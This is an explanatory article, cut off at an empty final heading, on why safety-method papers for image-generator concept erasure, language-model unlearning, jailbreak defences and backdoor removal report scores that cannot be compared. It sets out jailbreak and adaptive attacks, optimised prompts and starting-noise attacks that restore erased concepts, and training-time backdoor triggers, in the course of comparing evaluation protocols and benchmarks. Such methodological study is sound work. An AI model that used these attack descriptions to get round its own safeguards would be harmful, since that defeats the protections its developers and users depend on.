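# Why safety method papers keep inventing their own evaluation protocols

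## What is an evaluation protocol, and what do these four kinds of method claim?

In machine learning, an evaluation protocol is the full set of choices behind a reported score: the model tested, the data, the attacks or probing questions, the number of attempts, the judge of the outputs, and the rule for converting judgements into a score. Researchers who propose a safety method for an AI model usually choose the protocol themselves and often design part of it. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups across ten papers on automated attacks against language models.

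Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show the consequences. Both alter Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a celebrity's face. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) assembled a "modified evaluation set" because an earlier one covered only three celebrities, all white men, and a single painter. They used classifiers to detect the unwanted concept and measured damage to other images with CMMD, a statistical distance between the altered model's pictures and the original's. Their method gave a better trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving other images than seven earlier methods in three of four categories, and roughly tied with one of them in the fourth. A month later, in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain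 Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with 15 others on six concepts. They measured damage with detection rates and CLIP score, an automatic rating of how well an image matches its prompt, and added five attacks, including one they had invented. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate.

The papers do not show which of the two methods works better, because their erasure scores come from different sets of concepts and their damage scores lie on different scales. Nobody did anything improper, and Chatthee and colleagues had a good reason to widen the old test set, but the change meant that their scores could not be compared directly with those already published.

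### What the methods promise

*Concept erasure* changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. If a painter has been successfully erased, a prompt for a picture in that painter's style should yield images that don't resemble the painter's work (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). Some methods retrain parts of the model, some calculate new weights directly, and some leave the weights alone and intervene during generation. The model should still be able to draw everything else, which is hardest for concepts similar to the erased one. Chatthee and colleagues, for example, check whether a model can still draw Will Smith after Barack Obama has been erased. Scores with similar names can have opposite meanings. Kim and Qi define an "erasure success rate" as the share of images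 in which a classifier still finds the concept, so lower is better, while the "erasure rate" of Li and colleagues is one minus that kind of share, so higher is better.

*LLM unlearning* changes a trained language model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it, without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers divide the material into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. *Leak@k* (2025) describes one setting of TOFU, a benchmark built on fictional authors, in which the model has to forget 20 authors and keep 180. The model also has to keep its general ability. To test unlearning of hazardous biology knowledge, *Leak@k* uses 1,273 questions on the forget side and MMLU, a broad academic exam, on the retain side. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition of success,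 under which unlearning is exact when the method produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the forget set would. Matching answers on a finite list of prompts do not establish that. Many real requests do not identify a set of training records, since a fact may have entered the model from sources that nobody can list.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt or other technique that gets round the refusal. A *jailbreak defence* tries to stop this, either by adding filters and other safeguards around the model or by changing the model itself. It should also leave harmless requests alone, so *TERM* (2026), which proposes one, plots the share of attacks blocked against the share of harmless requests wrongly refused. Its defence beats seven others on both measures, on all three of the main models tested.

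*Backdoor removal* tries to undo sabotage done during training. In the classic case, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to a fraction of the training images and changes their labels. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of backdoor defences, defines two measures of the result. The attack success rate here means the share of triggered inputs that set off the hidden behaviour, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A removal method should lower the attack success rate and leave clean accuracy unchanged.

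### The parts of a protocol

Suppose a team has built a filter against jailbreaks and wants to show that it works. The team has to settle every row of this table before it can report a number.

| Part | Question it answers | The team's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which system gets the defence? | One open chat model with 7 billion parameters |
| Data | Which inputs? | 100 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones |
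| Attack or probe | How does the tester try to break it? | A fixed role-play story wrapped around each harmful request |
| Budget | How much effort may the attacker spend? | Three answers per request |
| Judge | What decides whether an answer is a success for the attacker? | A list of refusal phrases; an answer with none of them counts |
| Metric | Which quantities go into the paper? | Attack success rate, and refusals of harmless requests |
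| Baselines | Compared with what? | The model without a filter, and two older filters |
| Aggregation | How do single judgements become one score? | A request counts as broken if any of its three answers succeeds |

The attack and budget rows should follow from a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences of image classifiers and similar systems, treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of security either can't be refuted by any experiment or can be refuted by a trivial one. The invented team has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the attacker knows nothing about the filter and gives up after three tries. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the filter, would test a stronger claim.

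The central number in such a table is the attack success rate, or ASR. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right], \qquad K_i \le K$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is one request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to it on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the budget, and $K_i$ is the number of attempts the tester made on request $i$, which may be smaller than $K$ if the attack stops early. The bracket contributes 1 if at least one attempt worked. The formula therefore gives a share of requests, although its name refers to attacks, and a larger budget can raise that share even if the attack gets no better. Nguyen and colleagues calculate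 that if attempts are independent and each succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 90 will work is about 60%.

The invented team now has 300 saved answers. Its phrase list finds at least one answer without a refusal for 30 of the 100 requests, so the ASR is 30%. A colleague then gives the same answers to a second judge, a language model instructed to count only answers that would really help someone do harm. This judge finds at least one such answer for 12 requests, so the ASR is 12%. For the other 18 requests counted by the phrase list, the chat model had rambled on in character, neither refusing nor helping. Only $J$ changed between the two figures. Real gaps can be far wider. For attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages, Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a model as judge.

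It would seem to follow that everyone should use one judge. That helps less than one might expect, because a judge can make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this for the simple case of one answer per request. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is then

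$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems are equally safe, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These values follow if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, even though only the judge's errors differ.

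### Why absence is hard to score

Image classification is the usual example of a well-behaved benchmark. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system's score depends on how often its guesses match the labels. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues for trusting the rankings more than the scores, because a model that does better on ImageNet also tends to do better on other image collections, even though its absolute error rate does not transfer reliably.

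A safety method makes a different kind of claim, that something is no longer there. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since a defence is effective only if no attack gets past it. Random testing gives weak support for such a claim. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A team that runs 500 randomly drawn prompts and sees no failure can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6% for prompts drawn in the same way. It has learned very little about prompts that somebody searches for on purpose. Worst-case performance has to be tested by searching for failures, because a decent sample is only enough to measure average performance. If the search finds none, that may just mean the searcher was not good enough.

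There is also no full list of possible failures. Erasing "vehicle" from an image generator should also erase "car", "red car" and "small car", as *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, and the list can be extended indefinitely. Failures can also turn up where earlier testers had hardly looked. Most attacks on erased image generators had searched over prompts, text embeddings or input images. Li and colleagues instead left the prompt alone and optimised the random noise from which generation starts, which brought back erased concepts in all eight of the erasure methods they examined. The methods' earlier scores had not measured their resistance to this kind of attack.

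The two goals also conflict. A chat model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, and an image generator that produces only grey squares has erased every concept. Milder versions occur in practice. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a jailbreak defence tested on 33 models, considers safety and usefulness together because Llama Guard, a rival safety filter, comes out ahead on safety but sacrifices usefulness. Abad and colleagues found that some backdoor defences suppressed a difficult attack only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Test sets can also hide the conflict. *BLUR* (2025) notes that unlearning benchmarks usually keep questions about forgotten and retained material well apart, and that methods that look effective on these benchmarks fail when a single query combines the two.

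Each method gets two scores, so calling one method "best" requires a rule for trading one score against the other. There is no agreed rule for how many harmless requests, such as how to sharpen a knife, a method may wrongly refuse for each jailbreak it blocks. Chatthee and colleagues therefore describe their results as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no rival did better on one score without doing worse on the other. Several methods can be Pareto-optimal at once, so two papers can each truthfully report such a method and leave a user with no reason to prefer either.

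### Different claims, different tests, different implementations

When two published numbers disagree, it matters why. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences in which researchers start with a loose concept such as "harmful", define it explicitly, build an instrument to measure what the definition describes, and only then take measurements. They want arguments about the definition kept separate from arguments about the instrument.

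The shallowest disagreements are about implementation. Two teams may use the same requests, attack and judge but let the model write answers of different lengths. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases, and that earlier papers had not standardised it. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in). Teams can resolve this kind of disagreement without any theory by adopting the same published setting.

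Teams can also test the same claim in different ways. Chatthee and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, and so did *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026). To test whether a style is gone, Chatthee and colleagues use a model that assigns each picture to one of 1,119 artists, while *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* checks whether the CLIP score between picture and prompt falls. A picture could plausibly pass one test and fail the other, for instance if it no longer had Van Gogh's brushwork but still showed sunflowers. Running both tests on the same images would show how often that happens.

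When papers make different claims, a shared test set won't make their results comparable. One unlearning paper may show that a model no longer states a fact, while another shows that the fact no longer influences the model. Xu and colleagues call the first result behavioural suppression and warn that the influence may still be recoverable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such results to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one in a medical trial, a comparison that is worthless even if both figures are accurate.

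It is not always obvious whether an evaluation is a harder test of the same claim or a test of a different one. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that after erasure with a method called ESD, the concept still appears in 26.5% of images under ordinary prompts and in 66.7% under prompts optimised to bring it back. The optimised prompts are a stricter test of the claim that the model can no longer draw the concept, and the 66.7% result counts heavily against that claim. But they don't test the weaker claim that ordinary users will seldom see the concept. Readers can tell which claim is being made only if the paper proposing the method states its threat model.

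## How do concept erasure papers test whether a concept is gone?

To test concept erasure, researchers typically give the altered model a prompt that names the erased concept, generate pictures, and run a classifier to detect the concept in them. They then check whether the model can still draw other things. Within this outline, almost every detail varies from paper to paper. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compares what was tested in nine papers that propose erasure methods and eleven that offer benchmarks, including itself.

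| Test | Method papers (of 9) | Benchmark papers (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that name the concept | 9 | 10 |
| Prompts that only describe it | 3 | 4 |
| Survival of other concepts, picked at random | 6 | 5 |
| Survival of concepts similar to the erased one | 0 | 4 |
| General image quality | 8 | 7 |

Most of the method papers covered between 7 and 20 concepts, but the MACE paper erased 100 celebrities and 100 artistic styles, and the UCE paper erased 1,000 styles. Only the MACE, SAGE and PGCE papers used prompts that describe the concept without naming it, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. These prompts matter because a method can break the link between the word "dog" and pictures of dogs but leave the model able to draw one. No method paper measured what happened to concepts close to the erased one, where damage is most likely.

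That last zero depends on what counts as a test of related concepts. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, credit MACE with one because its designers checked other artists' styles after erasing one. The counts also differ between surveys. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, surveyed ten method papers. They list 7 styles for UCE and 24 objects for a method called SPM, while Wei and colleagues list 1,000 styles and 6 objects. The two teams evidently counted different things.

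Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each paper had measured its results or only shown example pictures. All ten measured the erasure of objects. Seven also erased styles, but only the UCE paper measured whether the style was gone, and none of the seven measured how style erasure affected anything else.

The number of prompts varies as well. According to Moon and colleagues, UCE and ESD used one prompt per concept, MACE used five, and Receler used 50. When a paper uses only one prompt, it is usually something like "a photo of" followed by the concept's name, which few people who want a good picture would type.

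Papers that report the same metric may compute it differently. Researchers use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between two collections of images, to check that a model's ordinary pictures have not got worse. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) reviewed 20 method papers and found FID computed against three different reference collections. Eight papers used photographs from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned pictures, four used the original model's own output, and one used the images of UnlearnCanvas. Moon and colleagues computed FID in the two more common ways. Against the photographs, the original model scores 13.2 and the UCE-altered one 13.8. Against the original model's output, the same two models score 0 and 3.4. Lower is better in both cases, but a score on one scale can't be meaningfully compared with a score on the other. Five of the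 20 papers also used a metric that no other paper used.

### Three methods from 2026

Three methods from 2026 show little sign of these habits fading. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) rotate some of the model's weights instead of adding corrections to them. To test object erasure, they used the classes of CIFAR-10, an old collection of small photographs, and reported one accuracy for the erased class and another for everything else. They also erased up to 100 concepts in a single operation, which took 4.3 seconds.

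Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, also erased 100 concepts, but one after another, as removal requests would reach a company. They did this separately for celebrities, for styles and for objects or characters, and paired each list with 100 concepts that the model should keep. To test celebrity erasure, they used a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to identify the person in each picture. For objects and characters, they used CLIP to pick the right label out of 200. For styles, their evidence of erasure is a lower CLIP score and a greater distance from the original model's pictures, rather than a classifier's results. They also used an automatic aesthetic rating to show that the results were still decent paintings.

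The third method is PGCE. According to Wei and colleagues, its designers tested three styles, three pieces of copyrighted content and seven kinds of "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. The NSFW label covers nudity and, in most of these papers, violence and other disturbing material. Unlike most of their predecessors, they used descriptive prompts, but they did not measure whether erasure left specific other concepts intact. The two autumn papers by Chatthee and colleagues and by Li and colleagues bring the total to five methods from one year, each tested on a different set of concepts.

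Wu and colleagues had a good reason for their design, because sequential erasure is a different problem from joint erasure. After 100 celebrities were erased one after another, the model altered with UCE produced no recognisable celebrities, including the 100 it was supposed to keep. Pictures of those 100 were recognisable 70.6% of the time with the original model and 65.9% of the time after erasure with the new method, CEASE. A test that erases one concept from a fresh model could not have shown this.

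But a paper's choice of comparison also affects its headline result, because the strongest rival can differ from one measure to another. Wu and colleagues state that on style erasure, CEASE reduces FID on ordinary captions by 73% relative to the strongest earlier method. The figure matches the comparison with SPEED, which scored 188.8 against 50.3 for CEASE. The paper acknowledges that another rival, Sculpting Memory, did better than CEASE on this measure, scoring 42.5, though Sculpting Memory did far more damage to the styles that the model should have kept.

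### What the choice of test does to the scores

Fuchi and Takagi ran eleven published methods through one evaluation, EraseEval, which makes it possible to see how much a verdict depends on the test. Call the original model $f$ and the altered one $f_C$, where $C$ is the erased concept. EraseEval has three protocols, which yield four scores:

- In the first protocol, the prompt names $C$. A language model writes captions for the pictures from $f$ and $f_C$, and $M_1$ is the similarity of the captions. The score drops to zero if both the captioning model and a separate detector still find $C$ in the altered model's picture.
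- In the second, the prompt suggests $C$ without naming it. $M_2$ is the similarity of the two pictures themselves, and drops to zero under the same condition.
- In the third, the prompts are ordinary captions that have nothing to do with $C$. $M_3$ is the share of the original CLIP score that the altered model keeps, capped at 1. $M_4$ does the same job for image quality, with the distance CMMD.

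If $D$ stands for the CMMD of a model's pictures, the last score is

$$M_4 = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1 - \frac{D(f_C) - D(f)}{D(f)},\ 1\right)\right)$$

so it reaches zero once the distance has doubled. All four scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for each, including the two built on quantities where lower would normally be better or where a fall would be the sign of success. The overall score is the geometric mean, $M = \sqrt[4]{M_1 M_2 M_3 M_4}$, which is zero if any one of the four is zero.

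These are three methods' results for objects. SDD and AC retrain the model, and Receler adds a small trained module to it.

| Method | $M_1$: named | $M_2$: suggested | $M_3$: CLIP score kept | $M_4$: quality kept | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | 0.937 | 0.561 | 0.365 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AC | 0.501 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Receler | 0.957 | 0.659 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.877 |

A paper that used only the first two protocols could present SDD as one of the best methods, because it came second of eleven on $M_1$ and third on $M_2$, while AC came tenth on $M_1$ and last on $M_2$. Another paper could use only the third protocol and present AC as nearly harmless and SDD as a failure. Both papers' numbers would be correct. AC has the better overall score because SDD badly damaged the model's ability to draw ordinary scenes. Receler's results show that a method can do well on the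 first two protocols without doing badly on the third, at least on these tests.

The choice of objects matters even more than the choice of protocol. AC's 0.501 on $M_1$ is an average over six objects. It scored about 0.97 for a tench (a fish), a gas pump and a golf ball, 0.10 for a dog, and 0 for a cat and a frog. The first three belong to Imagenette, a small selection of easily recognised ImageNet classes that earlier papers had often used, and all eleven methods scored above 0.93 on them. The other three come from CIFAR-10. A team could therefore find that AC was as good as any rival or that it hardly worked, depending on which of these two groups it tested. Fuchi and Takagi generated only five images per prompt, so the individual scores are coarse, but the small sample does not explain a gap this large.

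A harder attack can also separate methods that look alike. Optimised prompts raised ESD's failure rate from 26.5% to 66.7%, and *M-ErasureBench* ran the same test on two other methods. Under ordinary prompts naming CIFAR-10 objects, the erased object appeared in 18.5% of images after UCE and 15.0% after Receler, compared with 96.1% for the original model. Under optimised prompts, the rates were 36.9% for UCE and 14.8% for Receler. The order of the three methods stayed the same, but the gap between ESD and Receler grew from about 12 percentage points to 52. Receler's designers had trained it against adversarial prompts, so it was expected to withstand some. That is a real advantage, but only against similar attacks. When *M-ErasureBench* used inputs other than text and had full access to the altered model, rates rose above 90% for methods without such training.

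### From UnlearnCanvas to a public leaderboard

UnlearnCanvas is one of several attempts to give the field a common test. Zhang and colleagues had trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, but it recognised the right style in only 56.7% of pictures from an image generator trained on the same collection. That is too unreliable to show whether a style has gone. They therefore took 20 photographs of each of 20 objects and used commercial software to render every photograph in 60 artificial styles. A classifier recognised the right style in 98% of generated pictures in these styles.

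Since every image has both a style label and an object label, a tester can also check whether erasing a style makes the model worse at generating objects such as dogs and horses. ESD and UCE each removed about 98% of the target styles, but the model kept 81% of its accuracy on other styles after ESD and 60% after UCE.

UnlearnCanvas requires users to first train the generator on its images, so it tests whether a method can remove styles the model has just learned from a tidy set of examples. Van Gogh's style or a celebrity's likeness may be harder to remove, because the model learned it from images scattered over millions of web pages. The benchmark does not cover people, brands or NSFW content. The comparison was also not fully neutral, because some of the benchmark's researchers helped develop SalUn, one of the nine methods tested.

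Moon and colleagues aimed for breadth. Their benchmark has 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of NSFW content. For each there are about 16,000 prompts, and the results cover six perspectives:

- whether the concept is gone and the pictures still look good
- whether pictures match the rest of the prompt
- damage to related concepts
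- prompts in five other languages
- adversarial prompts
- computing cost

In the test of related concepts, erasing Pikachu reduced the share of "a photo of banana" pictures that contained a banana from 80% to 20% with ESD and to 10% with Receler. This is probably because the model stores the two yellow things close together.

None of the seven methods came first on every measure. Receler removed concepts best, leaving them in 8.6% of images against 64.9% for the original model, but it came last at drawing the other things mentioned in a prompt. UCE had the best average rank, 2.8, but it came sixth at removal, leaving the concept in 25.0% of images. It still had the best average because three of the nine ranked columns measure removal, while five measure how well the model still draws. A regulator who cared mainly about removal would weight the columns differently and choose another method.

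The same benchmark shows that the choice of average can change a ranking even on a single metric. When the four categories count equally, UCE has the best FID, 13.8, and MACE comes fifth with 15.3. Moon and colleagues also report an average over concepts, in which MACE comes first with 13.3 and UCE third. MACE does badly only on NSFW content, which makes up a quarter of the first average and very little of the second.

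Moon and colleagues left out everyday objects because hardly anyone would want to erase "car" from an image generator. That is sensible, but most method papers test objects, so this benchmark has no scores to compare with theirs. For styles and intellectual property, the benchmark uses a vision-language model as the judge, which was right about 83% of the time on labelled test images.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) focuses on damage to related concepts, which earlier method papers had neglected. Its benchmark, EraseBench, covers over 100 concepts in four kinds of relationship. For instance, the tester erases "cat" and then asks the model for a tiger, or erases the sun from the pair "sun and moon" and asks for the moon. The overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for removing the concept, removing its synonyms and paraphrases, and preserving its neighbours.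 For visually similar objects, Receler scored highest of five methods with 77.6 and UCE lowest with 49.3. For artists, UCE came second with 60.0 and Receler came last with 41.0, because the classifier recognised neighbouring artists in only 23% of Receler's pictures, compared with 69% for the original model. The benchmark does not test adversarial prompts, so a method that does well on it can still be easy to attack.

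NSFW content is hard to test for because nobody can say exactly where it begins. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods on four existing sets of prompts. They first had three experts label each of about 8,000 images from the original model for nudity, violence and horror, because labels in the most widely used set, I2P, were inconsistent. Prompts from the forum 4chan had the most offensive wording but led to NSFW images only 23% of the time, while a set of 30 prompts written from templates did so 76% of the time. Most images from the 4chan prompts therefore contained nothing to erase, even before a method was applied. Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial training made methods considerably more robust, and that stronger erasure often reduced image quality.

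Wei and colleagues then combined tests of descriptive prompts and similar concepts in EMMA, a benchmark with 206 concepts in five domains and 13 metrics. The erasure method MACE suppressed an erased object in 98.6% of images when the prompt named it, but in only 70.5% when the prompt used a long description instead. MACE preserved 91.6% of other objects in general, but only 79.4% of those similar to the erased one.

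These figures need to be compared with those of the original model, which already failed to produce the object for 23.2% of the long descriptions, so MACE accounts for only part of the 70.5%. The test does not work for celebrities, because the original model failed to produce the celebrity in 92.5% of images from long descriptions, as it could not identify the person from the prompt. EMMA covers only five methods, none newer than 2024, and like EraseBench it has no adversarial prompts.

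### Four benchmarks, one question

By this point four benchmarks seem to have measured the same thing, which is how often an erased object still appears when an ordinary prompt asks for it. All four tested ESD and UCE. The table shows the percentage of images in which the judge still found the object, so lower is better. UnlearnCanvas and EMMA report the percentage successfully erased, so the table subtracts their figures from 100.

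| Benchmark | Objects | Judge | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas (Zhang and colleagues) | 20 | Classifier trained on the benchmark's own images | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| EMMA (Wei and colleagues) | 79 | Classifier trained on MS-COCO | 10.3% | 17.4% |
| EraseBench (Amara and colleagues) | 10 | CLIP | 24.5% | 41.8% |
| *M-ErasureBench* | 10 | Object detector | 26.5% | 18.5% |

UCE is ahead in two benchmarks and ESD in the other two. UCE's failure rate is about seven times as high in EraseBench as in UnlearnCanvas. The benchmarks use different objects, prompts and judges, and UnlearnCanvas also uses a different model. The table can't show which of these differences caused the reversal; that would require changing one at a time. It does show that a common benchmark can settle which method is better only if everyone uses the same one.

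Image quality rankings also differ between papers. UCE has the worst FID of nine methods in Zhang and colleagues' results, at 182, but the best category-average FID of seven methods in Moon and colleagues' results. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different reference images and Zhang and colleagues had first retrained the model on their own pictures. But a reader who saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of how UCE generally behaves.

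Later efforts have focused on shared software. The 2025 Generative Machine Unlearning challenge, held at a workshop of the computer vision conference ICCV, contributed a metric called ERR that covers both erasure and retention. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library, released in September 2026, that includes ERR among its nine metrics. The library runs twelve erasure methods through one pipeline, nearly all on the same version of Stable Diffusion, and saves the full settings of every run. Other researchers can add a method or a metric without rewriting the core code, which the earlier benchmarks did not allow. A public leaderboard compares all twelve methods.

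This removes many accidental differences between papers, such as unequal settings and different versions of the code, but it covers less than earlier benchmarks did. The leaderboard covers only nudity, and the library's basic measure of erasure uses the I2P prompts, which Moon and colleagues had already found weak. The original model produced NSFW content in 34% of images with those prompts, compared with 65% with Moon and colleagues' own prompts. Mansi and colleagues plan to add more concepts and newer versions of Stable Diffusion.

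Shared benchmarks show only modest signs of adoption so far. Of the 20 method papers that Fuchi and Takagi surveyed, one used UnlearnCanvas, although most of the 20 date from 2023 or 2024 and had little chance to use it. Wu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite neither the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark nor EraseBench. Two years after UnlearnCanvas, Mansi and colleagues still describe evaluation in the field as fragmented. Benchmark builders have mostly responded to the flaws in earlier benchmarks by building new ones, which also gives them a paper to publish.

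Reused tests tend to come from method papers. Wu and colleagues adapted their lists of concepts from the papers on MACE and SPEED, and Amara and colleagues took two of EraseBench's three measures from MACE. One likely reason is that a team that wants to beat MACE has to run it, and can most easily check that it is running properly by repeating the tests its designers published.

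## What counts as forgotten in language-model unlearning?

LLM unlearning researchers use at least four tests of whether a model has forgotten something. The strictest checks whether the model behaves like one that never saw the data. The others check whether it fails to answer questions about the material, whether it fails to reproduce the text, and whether the material stays forgotten after further training that might bring it back.

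A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a hospital removes one patient's record from a diagnostic model, and the model now answers every question about that patient with "I don't know". It passes the question test. But a model that had never been trained on the record would probably invent an answer, as it does for other unfamiliar patients, so the refusal suggests that the record was once in the training data. Conversely, a model that was never trained on a certain news article may still fail the question test, because it can answer from other training texts about the same events.

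### How five benchmarks score forgetting

Five benchmarks measure these ideas in different ways: *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), *RWKU* (2024) and *Who's Harry Potter* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023).

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Measure of forgetting | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Statistical comparison with a model that never saw them | No detectable difference |
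| WMDP | Knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks | Accuracy on four-choice questions | 25%, the level of guessing |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | Text reproduced, questions answered, traces of past training | Text and answers no better than a retrained model's; no more traces than it shows |
| RWKU | 200 famous people | Overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones | Low |
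| Who's Harry Potter | The Harry Potter books | GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 5, of answers to 300 questions | Low |

TOFU comes closest to the strictest test. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained small language models on the result. Since nothing else mentions these authors, a second model trained only on the authors to be kept shows what real ignorance looks like. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, they calculate a "truth ratio":

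$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a}\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded correct answer, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five wrong answers, $P$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponents adjust for the answers' length. If the correct answer is four times as likely as the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25. If they are about equally likely, the ratio is about 1.

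The final score, "forget quality", is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the model that never saw the authors. A high p-value means the test can't distinguish the two sets of ratios. None of the four baseline methods scored above 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 on the same task.

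A p-value is an awkward score, however, because it depends on the number of questions. Forgetting two authors uses 40 questions, and forgetting 20 authors uses 400. If the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions is 0.2 in both cases, the p-value is about 0.4 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. A high score on the smallest task is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable.

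WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and removed the most sensitive ones. Their unlearning method reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. WMDP counts virology as knowledge to keep, although one could argue that a model can't lose all dangerous knowledge of viruses without losing some virology.

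A benchmark's name doesn't always identify a single set of questions. One version of the WMDP paper has 1,520 biology questions and a method called CUT. *Leak@k* uses 1,273 questions, and later papers treat a method called RMU as the benchmark's own baseline. That question set and RMU evidently come from another version of the WMDP paper.

Lee and colleagues measure several kinds of forgetting separately. To test reproduction, they give the model the start of a passage and measure the word overlap between its continuation and the original. To test knowledge, they measure the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. They also run an attack that tries to tell the forgotten passages from passages the model never saw, based on how predictable the model finds each one. Their privacy score is

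$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

where AUC measures how well the attack separates the two groups. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and values near 0 or 1 mean almost perfect separation. A privacy score between −5% and 5% counts as a pass. These are some results for news articles:

| Model | Text reproduced | Questions answered | Privacy score | Questions on kept articles |
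|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set. NPO is a gentler variant that limits how far the model can drift. After NPO, the model almost never continued an article correctly, but it still answered most of the questions it had answered before. It also assigned the forgotten articles such low probabilities that an attacker could identify them. A paper that measured only reproduced text could therefore present NPO as a clear success.

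The retrained model's score of 33.1 also shows that zero is the wrong target for these questions. Measures that reward low scores can therefore favour a model that scores lower than one never trained on the data. RWKU uses such a measure. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) describes lower word overlap as better forgetting, and higher overlap on questions about neighbouring facts as better retention. RWKU covers more ways of asking than the other benchmarks, with 13,131 questions on the forgotten people, over half of them adversarial, and 11,379 on neighbouring knowledge. But it doesn't specify which training data to remove, and it would be expensive to train a large model for comparison without any data about 200 celebrities.

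### A few popular tests and many protocols

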